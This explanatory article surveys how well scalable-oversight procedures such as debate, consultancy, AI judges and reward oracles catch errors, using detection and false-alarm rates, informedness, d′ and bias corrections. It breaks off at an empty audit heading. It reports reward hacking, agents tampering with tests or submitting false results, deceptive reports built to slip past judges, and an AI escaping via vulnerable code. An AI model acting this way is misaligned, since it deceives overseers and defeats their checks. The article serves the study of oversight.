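# How often debate, AI judges and reward oracles catch real errors

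## What oversight procedures decide, and how they can be wrong

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, either because there is too much of it or because the system is better at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated it mainly as a shortage of time. A developer might want to reward a system according to how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but that would take too long to do for every training example. The developer therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether dirt is visible on the floor for a cleaning robot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasized skill, because the systems may outperform people at most of what a task requires. Researchers have proposed several procedures to address these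 problems. Each can end in a verdict that flags an output as bad or passes it as acceptable, and the verdict can be wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, write programs for competition problems and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, accept or reject them. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A node's subtree size is the number of nodes in the branch that starts there, including the node itself.) No tree on n nodes has a total below 2n − 1, but the submitted program rejected only totals below n. Asked for three nodes and a total of 3, it built a tree with a total of 5. The program passed 4 of 10 hidden tests. Without help, the smaller model traced the three sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial two-node case, found no errors and accepted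 the program. In another run, a second instance of the larger model first pointed out the 2n − 1 bound. The smaller model then derived the bound for itself, worked through the three-node case, which neither instance of the larger model had tried, and rejected the program.

Hidden tests show who was right about the tree, but much of the work developers want from AI systems has no such tests, and a developer who needs to judge many thousands of outputs cannot pay people to study each one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind expect human review to be too costly for every action of a powerful system. They propose giving most of it to a cheaper AI judge during training and a cheaper AI monitor after release. They concede that both will be less accurate than the expensive review and usually less capable than the system they oversee.

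### From input to verdict

In the simplest procedure, a judge, either a person or a model, reads the task and the answer and gives a verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this procedure to train a model on mathematics problems. Their judge, a smaller model, saw the question and the written solution but not the private reasoning behind it, and decided whether the final answer was correct. They asked it eight times and averaged the votes, so a solution that won six of the eight received a reward of 0.75. Turning such an average into a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing a cut-off. Experiments of this kind also assume a trusted judge, meaning one that is not working against the overseer.

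In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge questions this model, the consultant, for a fixed number of rounds and then chooses between two possible answers. The researchers ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for whichever answer it would give anyway. The design matters for error rates because it determines how often the consultant argues for a wrong answer. This happened half the time when the researchers assigned the sides, but only 12% to 29% of the time, depending on the type of task, when the consultant chose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who questions a single model and then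 decides whether to accept its answer is acting as the judge in a consultancy.

Debate adds an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where their only experiment was a basic one on images of handwritten digits. In the 2024 version of Kenton and colleagues, two instances of a model argue for opposing answers, by default over three rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one. The judge's choice becomes a verdict when one of the two answers is treated as the output under review. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must argue against it, so a judge who sides with the opponent has flagged the answer.

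In critique, a critic reports flaws in another model's output instead of defending a rival answer, and the judge reads both the output and the critique before deciding. In the proposer–critic debate of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer writes and defends a solution and the critic may endorse or dispute it, so the judge can also learn from an endorsement. In the 2026 training setup of Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, the critic's reward is the share of the votes that the solution fails to win. The critic therefore gains as much from persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as an incorrect one, and the procedure relies on the judge to tell the difference.

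A reward oracle replaces the judge with an automatic check that developers treat as the truth when they assign reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the main types. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. A test suite runs the submitted program on prepared inputs. The word "oracle" refers to how developers use the check and does not imply that it is reliable. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and a test suite that covers too few cases may pass a faulty program.

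A test suite can therefore be either the ground truth or the procedure being scored. For the tree program, the hidden tests were the ground truth, which is the label researchers score a verdict against. Researchers must obtain that label independently of the procedure they are scoring, so when they evaluate a test suite as a reward oracle, they need another source of ground truth, such as a larger set of tests or an expert reading the code.

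### Four outcomes and two rates

Comparing a verdict with the ground truth has four possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives the name of each outcome in papers that treat "judged correct" as the positive result.

| Ground truth | Verdict | Outcome | Name where "positive" means "judged correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Flagged | Error caught | True negative |
| Bad | Passed | Error missed | False positive |
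| Clean | Flagged | False alarm | False negative |
| Clean | Passed | Clean output passed | True positive |

The detection rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the procedure flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs that it flags. A count of mistakes alone isn't enough to calculate either rate, because each rate covers only one kind of output.

An oversight procedure can have high overall accuracy without detecting any errors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure in which the judge believes whatever answer the model gives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so this judge would also be more than 90% accurate, but its detection rate would be zero.

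A study must also define what makes a solution bad. The judge in Kenton and colleagues (2026) assesses only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct number through a mistake counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that passing the same solution would be an error under a stricter standard that requires valid reasoning. The definition of catching an error can be similarly loose. If a judge rejects a faulty solution for a fault it doesn't have, the table still counts that as a caught error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies check only whether the judge's yes or no was right. They assembled solutions in which experts had marked the actual errors, including a set of arguments about computer programs that all reach the right verdict but misidentify what is wrong. A judge who reasons this way may detect errors at a respectable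 rate on one set of problems but not on the next.

### Why a "false positive" is often a missed error

Much of the literature on AI judges counts accepting an answer as the positive verdict, whereas a positive test in medicine means that the test found the disease. Elasky and colleagues count endorsing the proposer as the positive prediction, so their false positive is a wrong program that the judge accepted. Recchia and colleagues treat correct solutions as the positive class. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is an incorrect response that earned a reward. This usage makes sense if reward is what one cares about, but it means that a reward checker's detection rate is one minus their false-positive rate, and its false-alarm rate is their false-negative rate.

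Readers can also misread an error rate by assuming the wrong denominator. For the same pair of Qwen models as in the tree example, Elasky and colleagues report that after a full debate the judge's verdicts on 976 programs included 8.7% false positives and 3.4% false negatives. The 8.7% is a share of all 976 programs, most of which were correct, so it doesn't mean that the judge catches 91% of faulty programs. Calculating the miss rate also requires the share of programs that were wrong, which can be worked out from the paper's separate breakdown of the critic's stances. The critic endorsed a wrong program in 7.2% of cases and disputed one in 19.2%, so 26.4% of the programs were wrong.

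About 258 programs were wrong, and the judge passed about 85 of them, so it caught about 173, a detection rate of 67%. About 718 were correct, and the judge flagged about 33 of those, a false-alarm rate of a little under 5%. The paper's main text calls the share of all programs a "false positive rate", which is misleading. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives informedness, which measures whether the verdicts carry any information about the outputs. It is the same whichever class one calls positive.

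### What each mistake costs

During training, the verdict is used as the reward, so missing an error rewards the model for bad work. Elasky and colleagues consider this more serious than a false alarm, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds reward from a good answer.

A judge can mislead training by passing a wrong answer or by flagging a right one. Gupta and Joshi describe a common training method that samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two of four answers are right. If the judge also passes one of the wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and that wrong answer gets the same upward push of 0.25 as the right ones (before a rescaling that does not alter the comparison). If the judge instead flags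 one of the right answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and that right answer gets the same downward push as the two wrong ones. False alarms are common in mathematics, too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rigid matching rules score many valid answers as incorrect, which deprives the model of learning signal.

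The better argument for worrying more about missed errors is that a model can learn to exploit one that repeats. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the result as a standing reward for that program. Training can steer a model towards writing it. Earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the check instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. A repeated false alarm often does less harm. If a check keeps rejecting "0.5", for example, the model can learn to write "1/2", which is equally correct.

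The balance between false alarms and missed errors shifts in monitoring, where a procedure watches a system already in use. A flag usually means that a person has to check the output. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers must check 500 of every 10,000 clean outputs, and their time was already scarce. The harm from a missed error depends on what the output can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, bases its argument on what it calls a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. In that setting, a developer can tolerate some misses and correct the model by further training. Where a single action could be disastrous, a detection rate of 67% would give little assurance, and even 99% might not be enough.

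### Wrong answers and misbehaviour

The tree program contained an ordinary error: the model that wrote it used too weak a bound. Misbehaviour is different, and includes, for example, an agent tampering with the tests that score it or reporting an experiment it never ran. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues include both in oversight when they describe its use after training as catching a model that "says something false or does something bad".

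An output can be wrong without any misbehaviour, as the tree program was. Models can also misbehave and produce an output that looks right. Gupta and Joshi report that some models, given puzzles meant to test whether they could infer a general rule, listed the label for each case instead. The checker accepted these answers because it tested only the labels. A judge who asks whether such an answer is correct may have no reason to flag it, because any evidence of cheating lies in how the model reached it.

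Most debate experiments measure whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues scored judges on nine question-answering tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect option. Elasky and colleagues scored judges on whether programs and puzzle solutions were correct. The case for debate as a safety measure is broader. Buhl and colleagues want debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its developer's work, for example by handing in false results, and their argument relies on inferring that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest. Elasky and colleagues say they test only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives the judge a more accurate signal of correctness.

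When dishonesty appears in these experiments, it is usually because the researchers told a model to argue for an answer they know to be false. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such results hold only if current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. The debaters in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues may have been poor liars, because they had all been through training that rewards honesty. A deceptive report would also be chosen to get past the judge, unlike an honest mistake, so a judge who catches two thirds of honest mistakes may not catch two thirds of deceptive reports.

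## How to tell whether verdicts carry information

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A procedure that flags every output catches every bad one, and a procedure that flags 30% of outputs at random catches about 30% of the bad ones. Under either procedure, a flagged output is no more likely to be bad than one picked at random. Informedness, also called Youden's J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is zero for both procedures. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect score. A negative score means that the procedure flags a larger share of clean outputs than of bad ones, so reversing its verdicts would make them useful. For the debate judge that caught 67% of faulty programs and flagged just under 5% of correct ones, J is about 0.62.

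Balanced accuracy puts the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean outputs passed, which equals (J + 1)/2. Uninformative verdicts score 0.5, perfect ones score 1, and the debate judge scores 0.81. Ordinary accuracy weights bad and clean outputs by their numbers, so the hypothetical judge that accepts every answer can be more than 90% accurate with a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

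### How errors distort a comparison between models

Developers often run a judge over the outputs of two models and compare the shares it flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what an imperfect judge does to such a comparison. Let x be the true base rate of bad outputs and y the share that the judge flags, and write TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-alarm rate. Then

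y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

The first term counts the bad outputs that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Since TPR − FPR is J, the equation can be rearranged as y = FPR + J·x. A model with no bad outputs at all still has a share FPR of them flagged, and each extra percentage point of bad outputs adds only J points to the share flagged. When one model's result is subtracted from another's, the constant FPR cancels, which leaves

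Δy = J·Δx

A judge that catches 70% of bad outputs and flags 10% of clean ones has a J of 0.6. If 10% of one model's outputs are bad, the judge flags 7% + 9% = 16% of them. If 20% of another model's are bad, it flags 14% + 8% = 22%. The models' true error rates differ by ten points, but their flag rates differ by only six. With a J of 0.1, the flag rates would differ by one point, and a developer would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

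The share of outputs flagged can also be right by accident. At a base rate of 25%, the same judge flags exactly 25% of outputs because the number of bad outputs it misses equals the number of clean ones it flags. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an AI judge made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other. The errors partly cancelled, so the overall rate moved by only four points, and a developer could trust the judge's total but not its individual verdicts.

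The shrinkage formula assumes that the judge has the same two error rates on both models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of related models. A judge with this bias can produce a gap between two models that perform equally well, whatever its J.

### Two judges at a low base rate

*Balanced Accuracy* includes a worked case from a safety evaluation at Meta, in which two judges gave verdicts on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them (8.3%) bad. Judge A caught 63 of the bad outputs and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 clean ones. Judge B caught 47 bad outputs and wrongly flagged 69 clean ones. Judge A therefore has a detection rate of 0.76 and passes 0.85 of clean outputs, compared with 0.57 and 0.92 for judge B. J, the sum of these two rates minus 1, is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B.

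The order reverses on accuracy, where judge A scores 85% and judge B scores 90%. Clean outputs outnumber bad ones eleven to one, so judge A's 64 extra false alarms outweigh the 16 extra bad outputs it caught. Judge B also has the higher F1 score, at 0.47 against 0.45. F1, a common measure in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flags that are right. It ignores the clean outputs a judge correctly passed, which make up most of both judges' verdicts.

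Collot and colleagues call judge A the correct choice, and for comparing models it probably is, because it shrinks true differences less. For deciding which outputs a person should inspect, the choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed bad output. Replacing judge B with judge A adds four false alarms for each extra bad output caught. Most safety teams would accept that, but J would be higher for judge A even if it added ten, because J gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. At this base rate, one missed bad output therefore counts as much as eleven false alarms.

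The number of false alarms per bad output caught rises quickly as bad outputs become rarer. When 8.3% of outputs are bad, 63 of judge A's 196 flags (32%) are right. If only 0.1% were bad and judge A's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 76 of the 100 bad outputs in a batch of 100,000, but it would also flag about 14,500 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.5% of its flags would be right, so a reviewer would have to open about 190 flagged outputs to find one that was bad. Judge A's J would still be 0.61, higher than judge B's, but judge A would raise about 360 more false alarms than judge B for each additional bad output it caught.

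A J well above zero means that a flag raises the probability that an output is bad, but that probability may still be low. Judge A is 5.2 times as likely to flag a bad output as a clean one (0.76 against 0.145), so its flag multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 5.2, whatever they were before. Odds of 83 to 917 become roughly 1 to 2, while odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1 to 190. A flag from judge B is stronger evidence that an output is bad, since it multiplies the odds by 7.5, but a pass from judge A is stronger evidence that an output is clean. J doesn't show this difference because it combines each judge's two rates into one number.

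*Balanced Accuracy* also reports a simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five models whose base rates ranged from 1% to 50%. The researchers picked a judge by its score on a labelled set, then checked whether that judge ranked the models best. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew the judges' two rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. The margins might be smaller when choosing among competent judges.

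*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends a different metric, expected cost, when the harm from each kind of mistake is known. The developer gives each kind of mistake a weight based on its harm, then averages over the outputs. This would show whether judge A or judge B is better for any given use. The weights are hard to set for an AI system that might be deceiving its developer, because nobody has a good estimate of how much harm one miss would do.

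### When more detection is only more flagging

Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes compared debate with a simpler form of oversight on 73 AI-written programs, 34 of them bad and 39 clean. In the debate, Llama 3 405B argued that the program was safe, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B argued that it was malicious. Another instance of the 8B model judged. In the simpler procedure, which they call trusted monitoring, the 8B model read the program and gave a verdict without seeing any arguments.

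The judge flagged 14 of the 34 bad programs (41%) after a debate, and the model flagged 24 (71%) without one. Kraak and colleagues conclude from these detection rates that debate was less reliable at finding bad code and may have helped the larger model deceive the judge. But the judge also flagged 14 of the 39 clean programs (36%) after a debate, and the model flagged 28 (72%) without one. These false-alarm rates are almost the same as the detection rates, so J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.05 with debate and −0.01 without.

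Both values of J need an interval because a sample of 73 programs is small enough for chance to affect them substantially. J is a difference between two proportions, so its usual 95% interval is J plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The squared standard error is the sum of p(1 − p)/n for the bad programs and for the clean ones, where p is the proportion flagged and n is the number of programs in the group. With groups this small, adding one imaginary flagged program and one imaginary passed program to each group makes the interval more reliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same adjustment. With debate, it changes 14 of 34 to 15 of 36, and 14 of 39 to 15 of 41. The interval for J is then −0.17 to 0.27 with debate and −0.22 to 0.19 without.

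Neither set of verdicts is distinguishable from flagging at random. The debate clearly reduced the number of programs the judge flagged, from 52 to 28. Perhaps the larger model's arguments made bad programs look clean, but if so, they had about the same effect on the clean ones. The experiment doesn't show that debate is useless on such code, since a J of 0.25 would be useful and lies inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take roughly 180 programs of each kind.

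Kraak and colleagues also report F1 scores of 45% with debate and 56% without. Flagging all 73 programs without reading them would score 64%, higher than either procedure, so the gap between the two scores is not clear evidence that the simpler procedure is better.

Estimates from larger samples can also be uncertain when one kind of output is scarce. Even with 1,000 labels, the same method gives intervals of 0.51 to 0.70 for judge A at Meta and 0.38 to 0.60 for judge B. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 83 bad outputs, so labelling another thousand clean ones would hardly reduce it.

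### Correcting the share of outputs flagged

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, the equation y = FPR + J·x can be solved for the true base rate:

x = (y − FPR)/J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, now named after them, in 1978 for medical screening. If the judge with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 16% of a batch, the correction estimates that (0.16 − 0.10)/0.6, or 10%, is truly bad. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to an AI classifier that decided whether two items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a labelled set, the classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was about 0.84. The researchers then corrected its counts over 65,704 pairs. Where the classifier called less than its false-alarm rate of 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would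 give a negative share, so they set the estimate to zero.

The correction requires a judge that is better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states, and the judge's error rates must be the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. The base rate of errors in the outputs can differ between the two sets. Lee and colleagues consider this the correction's main advantage, because developers often build a labelled set with many errors and then use the judge on outputs where errors are much rarer.

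The main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction is prediction-powered inference, which measures the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth on the labelled set, then subtracts that gap from the share flagged elsewhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples it gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction from the same labels. Their proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the whole. If they aren't, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if half of the labelled outputs are bad, a judge that flags 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones will flag 40% of them, ten points too few. If only 10% of a new batch is bad, the same judge will flag 16% of it, and adding ten points gives an estimate of 26%. So prediction-powered inference is the better choice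 when someone can label a random sample of the outputs being assessed, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the labels come from a set with a different share of bad outputs.

Both depend on a judge whose verdicts carry information, but the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on it much more, because it divides by J. Any error in the share flagged, or in the estimated false-alarm rate, is multiplied by 1/J. Using the debate judge's measured rates on the 73 programs, the formula would put the share of bad programs in a new batch at 2% if the judge flagged 36% of them, and at 78% if it flagged 40%. At 35% flagged, the result is below zero, and above about 41% it exceeds 100%.

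*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J doubles the width of the interval. The paper also tests a case where J differs between two models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with an interval that includes zero. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and its 95% interval, from 49 to 19 points behind, excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered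 inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates, J, and the difference in J between the models, each with an interval, before relying on any corrected figure. This is good advice, but these checks don't guarantee that the corrected figure is right. On mathematics questions the checks looked fairly good, with J between 0.40 and 0.67 and no clear difference between the models. Yet the shared correction gave one model a confident lead when the two were within half a point of each other.

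The formula cannot correct the verdicts of a judge that flags nothing, because when y is zero the corrected share is zero or negative whatever the error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which an automated judge raised no flags but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Too few labels can also produce a negative share. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's two rates on a film catalogue was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

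Correcting an AI judge's count takes human labels, and Lee and colleagues work out when a developer would do better to use those labels alone. Suppose the judge is equally good on bad and clean outputs, half the outputs are bad, and the judge can read an unlimited number of them. The corrected estimate is more precise than a plain count of the human labels only if J is above about 0.71, and the threshold is higher for other base rates. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

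### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

Two judges can differ because one is better at telling bad outputs from clean ones, or because one flags more readily. Measuring the share of bad outputs and the share of clean outputs each judge flags, at a single cut-off, does not separate these causes. Many procedures produce a score before a verdict, and moving the cut-off raises or lowers both rates together. With the judge that votes eight times on each mathematics solution, a developer could flag every solution with at least one vote against it, which would catch many wrong solutions but also flag many right ones. Flagging only solutions with all eight votes against them would flag fewer of both.

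The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the procedure flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random flagging lies on the diagonal between them, and J is the height of a point above that diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the procedure scores a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC covers all cut-offs, a judge with an excellent AUC may still pass nearly everything if the developer's cut-off is too lenient.

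Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, makes it possible to separate the two from one pair of rates, at the price of an assumption. It treats each output as producing some amount of evidence that it is bad. The evidence follows a bell curve for clean outputs and another, shifted upward, for bad ones, and the judge flags whatever exceeds a threshold. If both curves have the same width, then, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

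d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1). The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves in units of their width. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that the judge is reluctant to flag.

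For judge A at Meta, z is 0.70 for the detection rate and −1.06 for the false-alarm rate, so its sensitivity, d′, is 1.76 and its threshold, c, is 0.18. For judge B, d′ is 1.60 and c is 0.64. The judges are closer in sensitivity than their J values of 0.61 and 0.49 suggest, because most of the gap in J comes from judge B's stricter threshold. With its threshold at the midpoint, judge B would have a J of about 0.58. A developer who could get judge B to flag more readily, perhaps by rewording its instructions, might not need judge A. On the 73 programs, the results with and without debate differ almost entirely in threshold, since d′ is 0.14 with debate and −0.04 without, while c goes from 0.29 to −0.56.

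A good judge with a strict threshold can therefore have a low J, and a strict threshold may be right when bad outputs are rare. If judge A raised its threshold to c = 2, it would catch only 13% of bad outputs and flag 0.2% of clean ones, so J would fall to 0.13. But if only 0.1% of outputs were bad, about 6% of its flags would be right instead of 0.5%, which a team with few reviewers might prefer. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest J, which is sensible for comparing models but often wrong for deciding which outputs to inspect.

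Another of their cases shows the same conflict. On 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 20%, one judge caught 50 of 200 bad outputs with 20 false alarms, and a second caught 40 with none. J is 0.225 for the first judge and 0.20 for the second, so they call the first better. But the first judge's d′ is only about 1.3, while the formula gives the second an infinite d′, since z of zero is minus infinity. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs, and gives the second judge a d′ of about 2.4. Even if that judge's true false-alarm rate were 0.4%, about the highest compatible with no false alarms in 800, its d′ would be 1.8. On these figures, the second judge seems to discriminate better.

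The assumption of equal widths may not hold for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. In all 42 conditions, this evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones. When the widths differ, the d′ computed from one pair of rates changes as the threshold moves, so it no longer cleanly separates the ability to discriminate from the choice of threshold. Cacioli used a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths. On that measure Mistral 7B scored well above Llama 3 8B (1.97 against 1.39), but on AUC it scored below (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli warns that Mistral's d′ figure depended heavily on how he grouped the data. He tested models' confidence in their own answers, not judges' assessments of someone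 else's, so it is unclear how large the problem is for oversight. Where scores are available, the whole ROC curve is safer than a d′ taken from one point.

### Macro-F1, correlation and the agent score difference

Papers on AI judges rarely report the same metrics. The table gives the main ones for the two Meta judges and for the two procedures on the 73 programs, all computed from the published counts.

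| Measure | Collot and colleagues, judge A | Judge B | Kraak and colleagues, debate | No debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 14 of 34 | 24 of 34 |
| Clean outputs flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 14 of 39 | 28 of 39 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
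| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| d′ | 1.76 | 1.60 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Threshold c | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.29 | −0.56 |

The F1 row is the most misleading, because F1 rises with the base rate even if the judge is no better, and the base rate was 47% on the programs and 8% at Meta. Judge A, whose verdicts are quite informative, has the same F1 as a debate judge whose verdicts may be worthless, and the procedure without debate has the highest F1.

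Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with bad outputs as the positive class and one with clean outputs. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, and it correctly ranks both procedures on the 73 programs far below the Meta judges. But it still includes precision, so it changes with the base rate, and it is higher for judge B than for judge A. A reader who sees only a macro-F1 of 0.7 can't tell whether the judge misses many bad outputs or bad outputs were rare in the test.

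The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and ground truth, with each coded as 0 or 1. Like J, it is zero for random flagging and doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. It can be written as J multiplied by a factor:

MCC = J · √[x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))]

where x is again the base rate and y the share flagged. When the two are equal the factor is 1 and the correlation equals J. When bad outputs are much rarer than flags, the factor is small. Judge A's correlation would be 0.62 at a base rate of 50%, and it is 0.43 at 8.3%. At 0.1% it would be 0.055, slightly below judge B's 0.059, so the order of the judges would reverse although neither had changed.

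*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) attributes this to the coefficient combining informedness with markedness, which is the difference in error rate between flagged and passed outputs. The coefficient is useful to someone who must act on verdicts at one known base rate, but across studies with different base rates it doesn't show whether a low figure comes from a poor judge or from scarce errors. It is also undefined if the judge flags nothing or everything, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer note in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026). J is zero in those cases.

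The agent score difference starts from the agent's incentives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose it to measure how much an oversight procedure favours an agent that argues for the truth. They run each question twice, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once for a false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the agent each time. The score is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

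where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer when the agent defends it, and p(false) is its probability for the false answer when the agent defends that. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge that believes whatever it hears gives both agents probability 1, and the score is zero.

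The measure is closely related to J. If believing an agent counts as passing its answer, p(true) is the share of clean answers passed, p(false) is the share of bad answers missed, and J is p(true) − p(false), which is 0.2 in the example. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference, so a judge that believes the truthful agent with probability 0.2 and the lying one with probability 0.15 also scores 0.29, but its J is only 0.05. To avoid infinite values, the researchers used a version based on squared errors. As they write it, this version simplifies to 2[p(true) − p(false)], or twice J.

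One experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On the squared-error version of the score, which has a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge alone scored 1.24. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, so this judge did much worse after talking to one persuasive agent than it did on its own. Dividing by two gives J-like values of about 0.7 for debate, 0.6 for the judge alone and 0.14 to 0.18 for consultancy. This ordering fits what one would expect of a weak judge that is easily persuaded, but results from one judge model and 100 easy questions can't show that it holds more widely.

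The agent score difference fixes which side the agent takes, so it doesn't credit a procedure for the honesty of today's models. But it also doesn't show how often an agent would choose to argue for a false answer, and so how many bad outputs would get through in use. Because it is an average, a judge that an agent can fool completely on one question in a hundred scores almost as well as one that it can never fool, and a capable agent might look for that question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining a procedure's lowest scores as well as the mean, since a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI system to copy itself out of its developer's control.

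## How an audit establishes which outputs were bad

Detection rates and false-alarm rates depend on labels that mark which outputs were bad. In an audit, researchers draw a sample of outputs, label each one without seeing the oversight procedure's verdicts, run the procedure without giving it the labels, and count how many good and bad outputs it flagged and how many it passed. Most of the difficulty is in the labelling, because faulty labels can make a judge look much better or worse than it is.

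### The steps of an audit

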